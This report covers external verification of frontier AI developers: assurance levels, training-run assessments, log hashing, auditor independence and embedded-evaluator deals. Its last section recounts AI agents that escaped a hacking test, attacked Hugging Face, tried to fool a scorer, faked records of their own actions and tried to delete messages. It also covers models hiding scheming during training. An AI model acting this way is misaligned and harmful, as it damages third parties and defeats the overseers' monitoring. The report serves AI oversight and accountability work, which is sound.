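People who read an audit need to know how much of it relies on claims by the developer that the auditor did not verify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

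| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company, with conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline for advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
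| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, and wider coverage of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

On this scale, logs that the developer selected are not strong evidence, however carefully an auditor reads them. If AAL-4 is out of reach, no auditor can currently certify that a company has not deceived them in some important way. The containment claim may be easier to verify, because it concerns one system on one afternoon, and records from the cloud provider and the victims could expose a false account. A verifier might therefore have good grounds for confidence in that claim without being able to vouch for the whole company.

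Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its systems. They want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings are valid, and the findings to lapse when those conditions change. For example, a finding that the agents stopped at 14:50 on 9 March would not expire, but a finding that the repaired test network can contain them might lapse as soon as the developer gave them a new tool.

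### When access should begin

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its public release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, as saying, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". The escapes of 2026 support his claim, since the agents broke out during the developers' own tests. A check shortly before release comes too late to prevent harm by a model during those tests.

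Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) adds that evidence may disappear during training. It focuses mainly on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Suppose that halfway through training, a model writes in its reasoning that it will please its graders to protect its real aims. The developer notices and trains it on more acceptable reasoning, and the passages stop. Tests of the final model might not reveal whether it lost those aims or learned not to write about them, but an outsider with the earlier evidence would at least know there was something to investigate.

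Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment:

- **Checkpoint tests** examine copies of the model saved during training. The developer could run an outsider's tests on these copies and return the results, or let the outsider question them directly. Apollo prefers direct access because evaluators can follow up on what they find.
- **Data inspections** examine the training material, including the tasks, the model's attempts at them and the rewards it received. These can reveal whether training rewarded scheming, which tests of a checkpoint cannot establish.
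- **Process reviews** examine what the developer saw during training and how it responded. Each correction might be sensible, but a long series of them could teach a model to hide the signs of a problem.

This work can take place while training continues, so Apollo doesn't expect it to delay releases. It says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training than afterwards, and it accepts that nobody yet knows how to test for it correctly. Apollo also plans to carry out such assessments, so it has an interest in their becoming standard. But a verifier cannot examine a checkpoint that the developer has deleted, which is a reason to keep the material even before anyone knows how best to use it.

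OpenAI has agreed to allow some access during training. In November 2026, it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo. The newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's promise to show Apollo selected unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training. The words "selected" and "relevant" may let OpenAI decide what Apollo sees.

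### Giving deep access safely

Developers have legitimate reasons to be careful, since a rival could profit from a leak and a criminal could misuse stolen weights. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators may also need to keep their test questions private. If a developer could train a model on the questions, good answers would mean little.

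The right protection depends on the kind of secret. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that fits in a few sentences, such as a new training method. A developer can protect bulk data by having evaluators work on its own machines and limiting how much they can copy out. These measures don't protect a training method, because an evaluator can simply remember it, so developers usually rely on non-disclosure agreements.

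**Supervised access on the developer's premises** is already in use. In October 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had office space and company hardware at Anthropic. They could use internal systems roughly as the company's own risk assessment teams do, but had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Such access lets a verifier follow a lead from one document to the next, but it does not prove that the developer's systems hold every relevant record. The ban on customer data could also keep evidence from the verifier if an incident began in a customer's account.

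**Secure enclaves**, also called trusted execution environments, are protected areas of a computer's hardware. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the tests, and the enclave runs only code that both have approved, without revealing either side's secrets to the other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that an enclave could also help confirm that the model under test is the one the developer deploys. An enclave can't show that the tests are good or what an agent did outside it.

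Nvidia's AI chips already offered the technology underlying enclaves in 2024, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. In July 2026, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) still listed secure access for independent third parties as a research priority. Enclaves for outside audits are therefore better regarded as a promising proposal than an established practice.

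**Cryptographic hashes** are the most useful of these tools for the containment claim. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing one character of the file produces a different hash. At 15:05 the developer could send an outsider the hash of its network log without revealing the contents. If it later handed over an altered log, the log's hash would not match the one it sent. Developers can also chain the log entries by including in each one the hash of the entry before it, so that an edited entry would no longer match the hash stored in the next.

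Someone outside the company must hold the hash, because a developer with sole control of the log could rewrite the entire chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes a similar point about logs that an operator keeps within its own systems. The hash should also be recorded promptly, because one recorded a week after the incident can't reveal changes made during that week.

A hash also cannot reveal an event that never entered the log. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log kept by the software that ran an agent. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software detected all 28.

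Hash-based public logs are widely used outside AI. Certificate Transparency records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and *Right to History* (2026) reports that it protects billions of them. The same paper cites a design in which a log of 80 million events needs only three kilobytes of proof, so proof size should not be a serious obstacle. As of February 2026, the paper reported no known use of such public logs for the actions of AI agents at the operating-system level. By September, *NovaFabric* (2026) had described a system that seals the record of an agent's whole session with a hash-based log and a trusted timestamp.

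**Cryptographic audits** would go further by letting a developer prove a result without revealing the data behind it. *NovaFabric* mentions research on proving that a model achieved a certain test score while keeping its weights secret. Such a proof would stop a developer from inventing the score, but the test might still be bad, and no one could use the score to check whether an agent sent a message at 15:20.

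A developer could send hashes of its network logs to an outside body every few minutes, starting long before any incident. The cloud provider would also need to keep its own record of the traffic, to catch messages missing from the developer's log.

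## Who verifies, who pays and who may publish

Suppose a verifier finds that an agent sent a message at 15:20, after the developer said all activity had stopped. The official deciding whether to lift the shutdown may never hear about it. The verifier's firm might leave the message out of its report because it depends on the developer for fees, or sells the developer other services that a harsh report would put at risk. Or the developer might have the right to cut the message from the report. Another verifier might not find the message, because the developer gave her access only to a different test run, or because the engineer who knew about it kept quiet for fear of losing his job.

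A verifier can be funded independently of AI companies but still depend on them to be chosen for reviews. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their reviewers, which experts told Reuters is a concern.

### Selection and payment in Gujarat

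Some of the best evidence on how auditors are chosen and paid comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required factories with high pollution potential to submit yearly reports from private auditors, who measured the factories' emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client to one who would not report it.

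Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules and left the others under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
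- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent technical staff carried out back-checks, in which they revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks showed that their reports were accurate.

The researchers also took their own measurements at factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

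Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some firms audited factories in both groups and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports.

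The researchers made most of the changes at the same time, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without repeat measurements.

AI auditors who depend on developers for repeat business have the same motive to please their clients as Gujarat's factory auditors did. But no agreed method exists for measuring whether a model will deceive people, so a second team can't check the result as it could a chimney reading. AI also has only a few leading developers and a small group of qualified evaluators, compared with Gujarat's hundreds of factories and many auditors, so even random assignment would keep pairing the same people. The law required Gujarat's factories to accept an audit, but a developer that admits evaluators voluntarily could turn away one it disliked.

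The results therefore apply best to checks of fact. A second team could search a random sample of the logs the first team read and compare findings. A regulator could introduce these back-checks before there were enough evaluators to make random assignment worthwhile. A judgement that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe next year would be much harder to back-check.

Central payment would also leave evaluators dependent on developers for access. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) includes this dependence among several objections to AEF-1, an independence standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient even if the developer pays nothing. A legal right of access would weaken that reason far more than a central fund would.

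### Other business and personal ties

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The letter called for evaluation organisations that AI companies do not own or govern, that have no "other significant commercial business" with those companies, and that accept no payment that depends on their findings.

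On the same day, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting company, would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

Accenture has a good deal of other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Accenture announced that about 30,000 of its staff would receive training on Anthropic's Claude models and that the two companies would develop products for regulated industries. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, it would be criticising something Accenture sells to its clients. This arrangement does not appear to meet the letter's condition on other business. Faculty may still do honest and useful work, but a minister in a crisis would have good reason to want a second opinion.

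Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but an evaluator that a developer might buy has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

METR has no comparable commercial business with the developers, so its critics focus on its people and donors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism to most members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman describes people moving between evaluators, AI companies and charities. He also describes funding from donors in the effective altruism movement, some of whose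 members give heavily to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. In his view, AEF-1 does little about these ties, because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Ties like these may give an evaluator a motive for bias, but the bias could go either way. An evaluator who hopes for a job at Anthropic may play down its faults, while one whose donors fear AI may exaggerate them. Disclosure helps readers judge both possibilities. A ban on evaluators who recently worked at AI companies would be harder to apply, since many of the people who understand these systems learned about them there.

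### Control of the question

A developer can also influence a finding by choosing what the verifier examines. An honest report that one test run had no incidents may reassure people about the whole company, even if agents escaped during another run.

Sometimes a verifier cannot finish the most important check. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

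Developers and verifiers can share control over what is examined. OpenAI has asked METR to examine its largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI selected the run, but METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access and can follow up on what it finds. This arrangement works for questions about that run, but METR would be unlikely to discover a problem in another run.

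Details of Anthropic's arrangements come from Reuters and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. The main accounts of OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026 come from thezvi, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

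| Verifier | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Limited to a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
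| Accenture at Anthropic | Test models and safeguards, and assess whether models behave as intended | Promised in September as "comparable to an employee's", but at an early stage and more limited than METR's in October | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training records, monitoring systems and some researchers | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
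| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse models' internals to monitor and debug training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in one large training run; a test of OpenAI's monitoring is also planned | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
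| Transluce, an AI evaluation organisation, at OpenAI | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment (whether models behave as intended) | Internal resources that the assessment requires | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |

Only METR's work at Anthropic comes close to general oversight of a company. The other agreements mostly cover particular questions. Goodfire's work is closer to technical consulting than to verification, since its main audience is the company it is examining.

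### What the companies may withhold

The developers have given up some control over publication since the summer. METR (2026) disclosed in a note on its independence that when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the results before publication. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose on their own that it had done so.

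Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. It now plans three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly.
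- The top tier, which so far includes only METR, adds employee-like access and carries similar publication rights.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier. Anthropic says it will consider giving it more access and greater freedom to publish after the current review.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic can require redactions from METR only within narrow categories set in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has cut too much, it can say so without revealing what was cut. METR also told Reuters that its report will describe the scope, access and other limits of its work.

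Anthropic limits what METR can see, but Clubic reports that the company will generally try to share details of a model's architecture, with internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic also withholds legally privileged information, which could become a problem in a crisis. If it asked its lawyers to run the inquiry into an incident, much of the analysis might be privileged, and METR would have to reconstruct the events from other records. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer colleagues able to catch the team's mistakes.

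OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and describe how it limits the conclusions.

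Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that an alert went off two hours before the official start of an incident. OpenAI declines to confirm this, and Apollo can't find the alert in the records. Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had refused to confirm something relevant to its conclusion, but not what the engineer said. That would help a journalist decide what to ask next. An official who had to act that night would need to know what the engineer said, so governments should have a confidential way to receive it.

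### Altman's pledge

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would follow, using the phrase "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio, that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

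Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

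None of this shows that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise, because assessors who can talk only to approved staff and cannot read their messages have less access than a normal employee. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary deal between AI companies and the US government, without mentioning Altman's pledge. Even so, he welcomes the work and thinks highly of the assessors. Apollo may not need access to Slack to test whether a monitoring system catches deceptive reasoning, but such access would be more useful for finding a problem that nobody had thought to include in the agreement.

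### The people who talk to verifiers

A verifier often depends on employees to point out which records matter. In early October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

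Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation, so talking to METR was his job. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

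Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean he was accused of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing. In an open letter, the three researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Wang warned that OpenAI's remaining staff would conclude they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

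OpenAI rejects this account. It said in a statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the breach of trust went beyond what their letter discussed, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said it remained committed to outside assessors and agreed with the letter that models' reasoning needs to stay open to monitoring. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the allegation involved sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went further than that.

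OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach was, because it generally keeps employment matters private. A company may have good reasons for such privacy, and some leaks deserve dismissal. But the public cannot judge between the accounts without the investigation's evidence, which OpenAI holds.

The dismissals could reduce what verifiers learn even if OpenAI was right to make them. An engineer who doesn't know what his former colleagues did wrong cannot be sure which conversations are safe, so he may say as little as possible. A written rule on what staff may tell a verifier would help, as would an outside review of any dismissal connected with such a conversation. METR proposed private staff interviews in October, but an approved list of employees makes privacy harder because the company knows whom the verifier is likely to have asked.

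### Six people and $71 million

METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo has six at OpenAI for four months. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to the summer pilot at OpenAI.

In Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. Evaluators with access like an employee's also get an employee's volume of documents, he says, and a small team will spend most of its time trying to keep up. He also criticises Anthropic's comparison of embedded evaluators with the examiners regulators place inside large banks, because those examiners work in bigger teams with decades of established procedure. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners also work for a public authority, and the bank doesn't choose them.

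Rough arithmetic supports Krell. Six people dividing up 70,000 agent records and spending one minute on each would need almost five weeks of full-time work. Software can do much of the sorting, though, and a team checking only the containment claim could ignore most of the records.

Money may be less of a constraint than staffing. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, for work that includes risk assessments and incident investigations. That is a large sum for a non-profit, but Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in their joint effort over five years. The joint effort, which has the most obvious commercial conflict, may therefore end up with far more resources than METR, which has the widest access.

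### Rules for auditors

Most of the rules that might govern these arrangements are voluntary or have yet to take effect. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful guide to the state and federal measures.

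| Measure | Status in October 2026 | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September by President Trump and six technology companies; voluntary | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | A state agency can designate expert, independent verification organisations, but developers need not use them |
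| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026; audits begin in 2028 | Large developers must undergo a yearly audit of catastrophic risks by a competent and financially independent auditor |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Very large developers would undergo assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce |

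The Accord's six signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as NDTV Profit noted in *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026). If one of the companies dismissed its auditor over an embarrassing finding, the Accord would give the public no legal remedy.

California's two laws should make it easier to identify qualified verifiers, but they don't require developers to hire one, and developers that do can still choose which one. Gujarat's regulator also approved auditors, yet many of them reported false readings while the factories chose and paid them. A register might discourage misconduct if the state removed auditors who failed back-checks.

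Illinois goes further and requires audits. The auditors' independence will depend heavily on how the state interprets "financially independent", because an auditor with no shares in a developer might still rely on it for most of its income.

Connecticut has approved a pilot in which the state can select up to five verification organisations. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This encourages companies to volunteer, but also to look for the most lenient verifier. A federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would let them criticise a developer without fearing the cost of a lawsuit, but people harmed by a careless audit might have no claim against the auditor.

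### Independent verification organisations

The California laws and the federal bills rely on licensed expert bodies, which American legislators call independent verification organisations (IVOs), to assess whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues think enthusiasm for IVOs is outpacing work on their design. Two of the four authors of their paper, published in November 2026, work for Humane Intelligence, an AI evaluation company, and so have an interest in the subject, but much of the paper's advice would limit what evaluators can do.

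Under the proposal, a separate oversight body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs and check that they continue to meet the standard. Before testing began, the IVO would record its question, its methods, the version of the system and the evidence it needed. The oversight body would decide whether the request for evidence was proportionate. If the developer objected, it would have to propose an alternative, and a neutral arbitration authority would make a binding decision. If evidence was still missing, the IVO could return a finding of insufficient evidence, so that a developer could not pass by withholding records that might have made it fail.

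The developer could correct faults or dispute the findings. Another IVO, or a group of them, would review technical disputes. An administrator would choose the reviewers and pay them from a reserve in a central fund, so the developer would not choose or directly pay them. This is close to the Gujarat system of assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks, except that a review would follow a dispute instead of a random draw. In Gujarat, random checks caught false reports that neither the factory nor its auditor wanted to dispute, and an IVO system would need random checks for the same reason.

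Kalkar and colleagues also object that current laws concentrate on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. They describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A faulty system that denied thousands of people their benefits would not meet that threshold. When Michigan's state auditor examined an algorithm at the unemployment agency, the agency relied on the system's outside developer for data and failed to provide credible, complete and timely records. They therefore want developers to share information with verifiers who examine their products in use, including at hospitals and public agencies.

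Kalkar and colleagues see a further problem in the small pool of evaluators, which overlaps heavily with the staff of AI companies. People who share the same training, friends and beliefs about AI may overlook the same things, even if no developer pays them. The researchers recommend teams with a wider range of skills, including knowledge of the places where people use the system. A team examining a hospital shutdown, for instance, would need someone who understands how the wards work.

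Arbitration would be too slow for the first hours of a crisis. A government that adopted the scheme could decide in advance which records a developer must hand over at once, and leave disputes about the rest for later. It might also want to give the public more than Kalkar and colleagues propose. In their scheme, the developer and the oversight body would receive the full report, and regulators and courts would receive it if the developer needed to correct something. The public would get a formal statement of what the IVO examined, the overall result and its limitations. That statement could show that a developer had failed, but it might not include enough evidence for outsiders to challenge the verdict.

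## How outsiders investigated the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the agents' records while its own inquiry continued. The researchers' account was unusually detailed for an AI incident, but OpenAI set the limits of their work and supplied nearly all their evidence.

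### Who noticed, and when

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can hack. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, when Hugging Face cut them off. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

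On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity inside its systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them while responding to the breach. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

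OpenAI's files showed that its agents held the credentials, and Hugging Face knew that an intruder had taken the same ones. The match is better evidence than either company's account alone.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. By its own account, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using internal software as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator control of that software. It took the software offline and tightened some controls, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these failures. A company has little reason to invent such embarrassing details,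 so they are probably true, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's account is complete.

### Three researchers, six days

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI commissioned the outside investigation from METR and Redwood Research and restricted the dates they could examine. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the investigators worked. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist.

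They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and expected to spend two days at its offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis.

The agreement covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. Six of the questions were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour.

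Several matters were off limits:

- the agents' earlier misbehaviour during training
- what they did inside OpenAI's systems after 13 July
- how far the attack had compromised security
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, inquiry and planned repairs were adequate

The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and read transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. They also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing too.

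### Checking whether the records were complete

OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test that selection, the investigators drew a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. They found only three of the 15 messages in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

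The investigators had missed about two-thirds of what happened. They had already warned in a draft that the gaps might hide important events. In mid-August, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI had found the transcripts with a simple search for any agent that had used the board.

When the investigators sampled another 100 messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and probably the right agent for six more. They concluded that they now had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that they could read a little over 90% of the activity.

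This check depends on the board itself being an accurate record. By the time OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, agents had gained administrator control of the computers that held the board. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed. They thought serious tampering was unlikely but could not rule it out.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. That model was one of the two that had attacked Hugging Face, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators caught no outright lies but were not confident they would have noticed one.

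### What they found

Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. The investigators could count the agents on the board with a text search, and the messages by sorting the board's entries. But they had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the transcripts to decide which agents had joined the attack, so the figure of 700 depends more on the model's judgement.

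Wijk and colleagues' account of the agents' motives is even more tentative. In July, Fortune had described the agents as looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. An AI classifier identified this as the main motive for about 60 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and classified about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

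The difference affects how a developer might prevent another attack. Keeping answers off the internet would remove one incentive, but an agent could have an incentive to deceive the scorer in almost any test. On the question OpenAI had added, the investigators found that the exercise did contribute. An estimated 30–40% of its targets were impossible to break into in the required way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

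Many agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

In around 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked part of the record of its own actions. These examples were small experiments and easy to spot, but a more skilful fake might leave no trace.

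### OpenAI's edits and OpenAI's own report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report. It sent back comments or redactions four times between 2 and 24 August. It limited the investigators to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100. It also cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators had the right to describe the scope and terms of their work. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the removals noted in the text.

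The investigators' wish to be invited back was a less visible influence on their work. Wijk and colleagues admit they worried that a harsh process might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They say this affected some judgement calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

The outside report (91 pages) and OpenAI's (37 pages) were both published on 26 August. They are not independent accounts, because OpenAI drew on the investigators' work. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report in advance and were not asked to check it. The outside report mostly covers how the agents behaved, while OpenAI's has much more on the damage, the missed warnings and the repairs.

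| Claim | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|
| An intruder broke into Hugging Face, which cut off access on 13 July | Hugging Face, from its own investigation |
| OpenAI's agents were responsible | METR and Redwood, from the agents' transcripts; the matching credentials also support it |
| About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack | METR and Redwood, from data that OpenAI supplied |
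| Staff saw warning signs in May, June and early July | OpenAI only |
| Agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems by 19 July | OpenAI only |
| The attack did not affect OpenAI's customer data | OpenAI only |
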